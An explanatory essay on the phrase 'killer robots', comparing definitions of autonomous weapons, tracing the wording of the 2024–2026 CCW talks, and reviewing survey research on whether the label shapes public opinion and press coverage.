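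Definitions of autonomous weapons differ on whether they cover a device as simple as a mine. A vehicle's weight or magnetic field sets off the mine without anyone approving the explosion, and the person who laid it does not know which vehicle it will destroy. The Red Cross has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon exempted them by name. Human Rights Watch and Heyns were writing about future robots, a description that hardly fits a pressure plate. It is less clear whether the CCW text covers mines, because the chair restored the word "identify" in the December draft, and it is a stretch to say that a mine identifies a vehicle rather than just detecting it. Some delegations feared that the word would narrow the description, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.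 The December draft also allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and mines would be obvious candidates because they have had their own CCW protocol for decades.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships have carried since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at them by itself, because they arrive too quickly for a sailor to approve each shot. A sailor can still switch it off, so the Pentagon considers it an autonomous weapon under human supervision. For Human Rights Watch and Heyns, its classification depends on whether having a few seconds to override it counts as real supervision. A campaign has good reason to leave the question open, because few people would protest against a gun that protects a ship's crew from missiles, and no navy would accept a treaty that banned it.

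Loitering munitions satisfy all five definitions. They circle over an area, look for a target of a certain kind, and dive on it. Israel's Harpy was doing this before any of these definitions existed, yet Human Rights Watch still wrote in 2014 that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist". It could have defended this claim by treating a machine that homes in on radar signals as merely automatic, but such a machine meets its definition as worded.

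The Terminator also meets all of these definitions, although they assume that a person turns the weapon on. In the film, another machine, Skynet, activates the Terminator and chooses its victim. If a human commander had given the Terminator one woman's name and it had attacked only her, the Pentagon could have classified it as semi-autonomous.

The definitions give the same result for the drone, which most people would not call a killer robot, and for the Terminator, which everybody would, but different results for the old, unremarkable weapons that governments actually have.

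### "Lethal" and "fully"

The word "lethal" in the official name of the Geneva talks causes problems there. A weapon that blinds or maims people is not obviously lethal, nor is one that destroys an empty radar station. A police robot with rubber bullets might be designed not to kill. Eveleth's 2014 article, which Nextgov reposted, contrasted what two groups meant by "killer robots". Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company that had just come out against them, meant machines that decide to use lethal force. Human Rights Watch meant any robot that could choose to use force against a person, lethal or not.

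Human Rights Watch was not consistent about this. *Shaking the Foundations*, from the same year, uses "fully autonomous weapons", "killer robots" and "lethal autonomous robots" interchangeably and is mostly about the right to life. But its subject was policing, where the narrow meaning is least convincing because officers are supposed to shoot only as a last resort.

The CCW group kept "lethal" in the name but removed most of its meaning. Under the December draft, a weapon still counts if someone can use it merely to injure people or damage objects. Phalanx, which fires at missiles, can therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if it kills no one. Reaching Critical Will reported that the drafters had also deleted a passage defining "lethal".

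The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would leave the definition broad and use the rules to address weapons aimed at people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it endorsed paragraph 25 but objected that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons aimed at people. It proposed to prohibit any that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording taken almost directly from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. It doubted that such weapons could reliably spare civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and expected that police forces and criminals would get hold of them too. For weapons aimed at objects it wanted restrictions, so that they could attack tanks and warships but not, for example, a bus that had carried troops in the morning and might be carrying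 civilians by the afternoon. The proposed ban is closer to the everyday meaning of "killer robot" than any of the definitions in the table, because it covers machines that target people but not Phalanx.

The word "fully" raises a different problem, because autonomy comes in degrees. Human Rights Watch needed the word in its 2012 report to separate its subject from drones. The word also supported the argument for a pre-emptive ban, since fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. But Popular Science's *Human Rights Watch Wants An International Ban On Autonomous Killer Robots* objected on the day the report came out that it was hard to say how autonomous "fully autonomous" is. A government can choose its own threshold. Under British military doctrine in 2011, a system was autonomous only if it could understand "higher level intent and direction". Nothing then in service could do this, so Britain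 could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything its armed forces used.

The Pentagon, the Red Cross and the CCW group all omit "fully", and Human Rights Watch has been moving away from it. By 2026 the word had become awkward for campaigners, because they no longer described these weapons as future weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported their view that armed forces had already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza. Anyone who insists on full autonomy has to prove that no person was involved in a particular attack, which is hard to do from the wreckage.

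### Why campaigners left the definition open

Wareham told Eveleth in 2014 that campaigners were reluctant to settle on one definition. "In fact there was a push away from that," she said. Eveleth attributed this to the organisations involved wanting different things. Human Rights Watch was looking for rules that might apply to particular weapons, whole classes of weapons or entire strategies of attack. Clearpath sold robots to the Canadian and American militaries and could not control how they were used afterwards. Its chief technology officer, Ryan Gariepy, found the term "killer robots" a little sensationalist and not very specific, but was willing to use it if that was what society needed.

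Tying the definition to one design would also have been impractical, because in 2014 nobody knew what the weapons would look like, and manufacturers could have avoided the definition by changing the design.

A treaty needs precision that a coalition can do without, because governments want to know which of their weapons they would have to give up. The CCW group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, and paragraph 25 was among the last things it settled. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a separate paper of the chair's suggestions on that paragraph, dated 31 August 2026, the first day of the final session. By Thursday, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch was asking delegates not to discuss it yet because he was "still doing some thinking on that", according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On Friday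 he read out his list of understandings, then stopped the clock so the meeting could run over.

Blaming the campaign's vocabulary for this would be unfair, because the states chose their own term in 2013, left it undefined, and disagreed about the weapons as much as about the words. They reached agreement partly by keeping the consequences vague. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that paragraph 25 was merely "descriptive", that nothing in the text required constant human control, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Austria, which wanted a treaty, complained a week later that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Paragraph 25 may change if states ever attach a ban to it, since a definition is easier to accept before it has consequences.

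### The words in use in November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and its main question was whether to start negotiating a treaty. By then, journalists used the phrase "killer robots" more than the people who had made it famous did. In its report on the September text, printed in The Express Tribune as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), AFP explained that critics called LAWS "killer robots", but the critics mostly used other terms in their own headlines that November.

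Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) appeared four days before the conference and uses "autonomous weapons" in both its title and summary. Fourteen years earlier, the same organisation had put "killer robots" on a report cover. The old phrase is still in the file name of the picture, which dates from 2022. The campaign itself used "autonomous weapons systems" in an August briefing for governments (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), and its news item from the middle of the conference was titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The menus for the general public on the same web page still include "Youth & killer robots" and "Race & killer robots".

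The Red Cross did not use the phrase "killer robots" in its August paper, and it used the formal term in the title of its statement during the conference, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also used formal language in June, when he told the Human Rights Council that the UN had long warned against "lethal autonomous weapons" and that "this reality is now upon us", according to AFP's report in Space War, *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*. Three days before the conference he called for binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Turkish news site Haberler's *BM İnsan Hakları Yüksek Komiseri Türk, otonom silahlara acil bağlayıcı kural istedi* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also said "autonomous weapons systems" in his message to the conference, but called them "merciless".

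A transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that states kept to the official vocabulary when they prepared for the conference in September. Russia, which opposed new restrictions and saw advantages in the weapons, spoke of "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and so did Britain. Austria usually dropped "lethal", as the Red Cross and the campaign do.

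Many headline writers used the phrase "killer robots", nearly always in quotation marks. The UN's own news service used it in the headline of its opening-day story, which Global Issues ran as *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026), although Guterres's quoted remarks did not include it. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) uses the phrase in its title and LAWS in its summary. An exception was Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, which left the phrase out of its headline but used it in its first sentence.

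On 21 November the 128 countries in the convention agreed to work on an instrument governing the weapons and to have a group of experts report back in 2028, Stanciuc reported. They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, after opposition from large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

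## Whether the phrase changes opinion or press coverage

Some critics of the name "killer robots" thought it frightened the public into supporting a ban, while others thought it made a serious subject sound silly.

The complaint that the phrase spreads fear came first, about a week after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. In *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, Ackerman, the robotics editor of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, called the phrase "an intentionally deceptive term" meant to scare people who did not know how robots work. Ackerman objected that "killer" implies a sinister motive, when a robot only follows its program.

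In February 2013, Human Rights Watch emailed supporters a petition to President Obama, warning that a killer robot might not comprehend a mother's plea as she defended her child, and that soon there would be "no going back". Wittes (2013), in *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots*, reproduced the email on the national security site Lawfare. He asked Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch, who had been debating the weapons there in measured terms, whether this was the serious conversation he had meant to start. Malinowski conceded that the language was "clearly over-simplified" and not what he would have chosen. But he replied that large organisations have to simplify when they gather signatures, and that he had never signed a petition that read like one of his own Lawfare posts. In his view, a slogan like "Save Darfur!" establishes what the public will not accept, and the more thoughtful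 discussion follows.

Gregory McNeal was not satisfied and replied in *Forbes*. In extracts quoted in Wittes's *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"* (2013), he accused Human Rights Watch of "scare tactics" and pointed out that its experts used the same language as its fundraisers. The experts said "killer robots" throughout a campaign video, and Steve Goose repeated the phrase in an article under his own name. McNeal was right about the experts' language, although *Losing Humanity* itself hardly used the phrase after the title.

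The charge reached the United Nations in May 2014, at the first Geneva meeting of experts on the weapons. Carpenter described the meeting in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014). Ronald Arkin, the roboticist behind the "ethical governor", criticised the campaign for "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view. According to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *Robocop* in arguments on the floor, and the speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons.

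Her main reply to McNeal was that his charge only makes sense if the name "killer robots" makes people fear the weapons more. Strictly, this is too generous to the campaign, since an organisation can try to frighten people and fail, and Mary Wareham later admitted that the title was meant to provoke. But the effect on opinion matters more than the motive, partly because Human Rights Watch's legal argument had appealed to the "public conscience" of the Martens Clause. Opposition that came from a scary name would be poor evidence of that conscience.

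A reader made the opposite complaint in a comment on Carpenter's post at Duck of Minerva, asking why anyone would use "comic-book like language" that opponents could use to belittle the issue. Disarmament groups had avoided the subject for much the same reason. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, thought the solution was to adopt the name. He cited Tyrion Lannister, a character in *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." The name did not stop governments from taking up the subject, since states agreed to hold talks less than seven months after the campaign's launch.

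### One survey with two wordings

Carpenter tested both complaints in May 2013 with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. Carpenter first asked how they felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines, using dry military language about autonomous "weapons" for half of them and "lethal robots" for the other half. Carpenter then asked whether they supported the campaign for a ban, calling it "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" for one half and the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" for the other. The phrase "killer robots" appeared only in the second question, as part of the campaign's name.

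The wording barely changed either answer, and the small differences between the two halves fell within the survey's margin of error. Carpenter reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* that, overall, 55 percent opposed the weapons, 26 percent favoured them and 18 percent were not sure, while 53 percent supported the campaign. She concluded that people are afraid of killer robots because the machines are frightening, not because of the label.

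A survey with that margin could miss an effect that a campaigner would care about. With 500 people in each group and answers near 50 percent, each group's figure has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √2 times as large, about 3.2 points, and the 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or roughly 6 points. A survey of this size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of about 9 points.

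If the name had added 5 points to the campaign's support, the two halves of Carpenter's survey would have shown support of around 50.5 and 55.5 percent. These average to the 53 percent she found, and the difference between them would probably not have been statistically significant. Her result is therefore good evidence that the name didn't create the opposition, but much weaker evidence that it had no effect.

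The order of the questions also made the test fairly weak. Respondents saw "killer robots" only after reading a description of the weapons and giving an opinion of them. Someone who has just opposed the weapons is unlikely to change sides because of a campaign's name. Reading the phrase once in a survey cannot reproduce the effect of seeing it in headlines for years.

The reasons people gave support Carpenter's reading better than the comparison does. Opponents most often said that machines cannot match human judgment of a situation. Many also mentioned accountability, empathy or the risk of error. Some did call the idea "terrifying", and one undecided respondent worried about "the terminator in real life". Opposition was strongest among active-duty troops, whose idea of weapons presumably depends less on films than most people's does.

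A majority also opposed the weapons in a poll that used their formal name instead of "killer robots". The campaign commissioned the poll from Ipsos in 26 countries in December 2018, and Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61 percent opposed "lethal autonomous weapons systems" while 22 percent supported them. Because the poll used only one wording, it cannot measure how the phrase "killer robots" affects opinion.

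### Reminding people of films

Carpenter used the same 2013 survey to test the influence of *The Terminator*. Half the respondents first said which blockbuster films they had seen and then gave their views on the weapons, and the other half answered in the reverse order. Neither seeing *The Terminator* nor being asked about it first made a significant difference to their views.

Kevin Young and Carpenter examined the question more closely in a 2018 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, which they summarised for Good Authority. Their sample was also 1,000 Americans, half of whom answered the film questions first. These data probably come from the 2013 survey, so the result should not count as independent. After controlling for other influences, they still found that neither the label nor the film questions changed opinion in the sample as a whole.

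They did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially when the film questions came first. The link with viewing habits may not be causal, because people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about machines going wrong. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order, but it appeared only among the most devoted viewers. For that small group, a reminder of science fiction may have the effect McNeal feared.

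Newspapers usually add a picture, which Carpenter's surveys did not. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested pictures on 1,936 American adults, but asked about artificial intelligence in general, not weapons. Each person read a definition of AI, alone or with a sentence about its benefits, a sentence about its dangers, or both. Some also saw pictures of Alexa and Siri, friendly-looking household robots, or two film villains (a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron from the *Avengers* series). The researchers then combined each person's answers to questions about developing, funding and banning AI into a score from 0 (least support) to 4 (most support).

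The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. But support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the sentence about dangers, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the sentence about benefits. These were the two most extreme groups, with only about 120 people in each, and the overall interaction between words and pictures was small. Still, the difference suggests that a picture of the Terminator above an alarming article could have more influence than the words "killer robots" in a survey question.

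### Changing the argument instead of the name

For *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told some respondents that autonomous weapons would protect American troops. He told some that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not. Among respondents who were told none of this, 48 percent opposed the weapons and 38 percent supported them. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual", and that it was too early to claim that the weapons offended the public conscience.

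His experiment cannot settle whether the name matters, because learning that a weapon would save soldiers' lives gives people a new reason to support it, while reading "killer robot" instead of "autonomous weapon" tells them almost nothing new about the machine. If anything, his results make the weak effect of the name more striking, because they show that opinion on the subject does change.

Carpenter criticized Horowitz's study in Duck of Minerva (2016). She argued that he had asked leading questions and presented only possible advantages of the weapons, never robots that malfunctioned or killed civilians. She compared this to asking people about torture after telling them to assume that it would find a ticking bomb. She wrote that conscience restrains people when something wrong looks useful, so an experiment about usefulness could not measure it.

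Horowitz answered on the same blog that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Carpenter had already shown that most people started out opposed, so he wanted to know whether they would stay opposed after hearing arguments on the other side. He also denied that her plain questions were neutral, because a person who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too. A longer version, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, added that nothing in the Martens Clause forbids people to weigh consequences when deciding what is moral. Carpenter replied that Horowitz had asked people to "turn their consciences off".

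She has the stronger argument on whether Horowitz's study undermines hers, since his unprompted respondents leaned the same way as her own. But his warning that opinions on an unfamiliar subject are easy to change applies to the majority in her study as much as to the one in his.

Nobody seems to have repeated the wording test in 2025 or 2026. Newer research examines what people object to. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found that moral conviction was common but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, while people were fairly permissive about the others.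 Neither study compared names, but "killer robots" describes the military use of AI that people like least, which may be why a milder name does so little to reassure them.

### What the name did for press coverage

Campaigners told Carpenter that the label had always been meant more to engage the media than to change opinion, and in 2013 she thought it had worked. She also says that *Losing Humanity* became Human Rights Watch's most-downloaded report. In *The Atlantic* in 2014, Rose Eveleth called the choice of name the smartest thing the movement had done.

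Yet that same year Carpenter listed it as a "myth" that the issue got media attention because of the campaign's name. She pointed out that reporters had been comparing military robots to *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* as early as 2007, so they did not need campaigners to supply the science fiction. But the name could still have greatly increased the coverage. Her two statements are compatible if the name worked because journalists already liked the image.

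The name also arrived alongside a famous human rights organisation, a Pentagon policy and a Nobel laureate, when drone strikes were already news, so nobody can separate its effect from theirs. The download figure has the same weakness, because people may have wanted the report for its title, its subject or the publicity around it. Article 36's earlier call for a ban had a plainer title, but the group was tiny, so any difference in coverage would be weak evidence of the titles' effect.

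Headlines are better evidence of how journalists wrote about the subject than of how much they wrote. When experts met in Geneva in May 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* ran "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a still from *Robocop*. Reuters used a similar headline and a picture from *The Terminator*, and Mashable wrote that "the robopocalypse might be coming".

An open letter from July 2015 and a news story about it described the same weapons in different terms. About 1,000 technology leaders and researchers, including Stephen Hawking and Steve Wozniak, released the letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. They called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" and warned that such weapons could start an arms race and help dictators or warlords carry out ethnic cleansing. The letter's formal wording resembles the language campaigners used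 with diplomats. AFP's story, *No sci-fi joke* (2015), had "killer robots" in its headline, though none of the passages it quoted from the letter contains the phrase. The story's first sentence mentioned "a science-fiction nightmare", and its picture came from the *Terminator* films.

The letter's famous signatories could surely have made headlines whatever term was used. It is also hard to say where AFP got the term in 2015, since reporters were themselves in the habit of using it and the campaign had spent two years encouraging them. The first picture in the story was of the campaign's London launch.

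### Humanoid robots and the weapons in use

A more recent objection is that the phrase makes people think of the wrong machines. In the 2025 book *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bareis and Bächle argue that films and public campaigns have strongly shaped how the public and politicians imagine these weapons. They think the fascination with intelligent machines draws attention away from "stupid" weapons that kill far more people. Their examples include rifles, the cheap Shahed-136 drones that Russia sends against Ukraine, and civilian drones carrying hand grenades.

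Targeting software is a fairer example than rifles, because the campaign never set out to deal with every weapon. Bareis and Bächle describe reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used a system called Lavender, which scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Lavender does not look like a robot, and it falls outside most definitions of a killer robot because it recommends targets and leaves the attack to people. Yet it can affect who dies on a large scale. Bareis and Bächle hold governments, armed forces and manufacturers responsible, along with campaigners, for giving the public a misleading picture of autonomous weapons as vehicles, missiles and drones.

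The campaign has always denied that it means humanoid robots. "We're not talking about the Terminator," Wareham told Carpenter in 2014, and she blamed the "silly headlines" on media that had not yet grown up on the issue. Campaigners claimed to be "de-science-fictionalizing" the subject, since their press releases moved quickly from an eye-catching title to real technology and law. That is a fair defence of the releases, but people who see only the headline miss the discussion of technology and law.

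Campaigners can also answer that they now apply the phrase to weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, not only to future ones. But the phrase still leaves out software that only recommends targets. The campaign's other slogan, "meaningful human control", suits such software better, because an officer who approves a computer's list without examining it has arguably exercised very little control.
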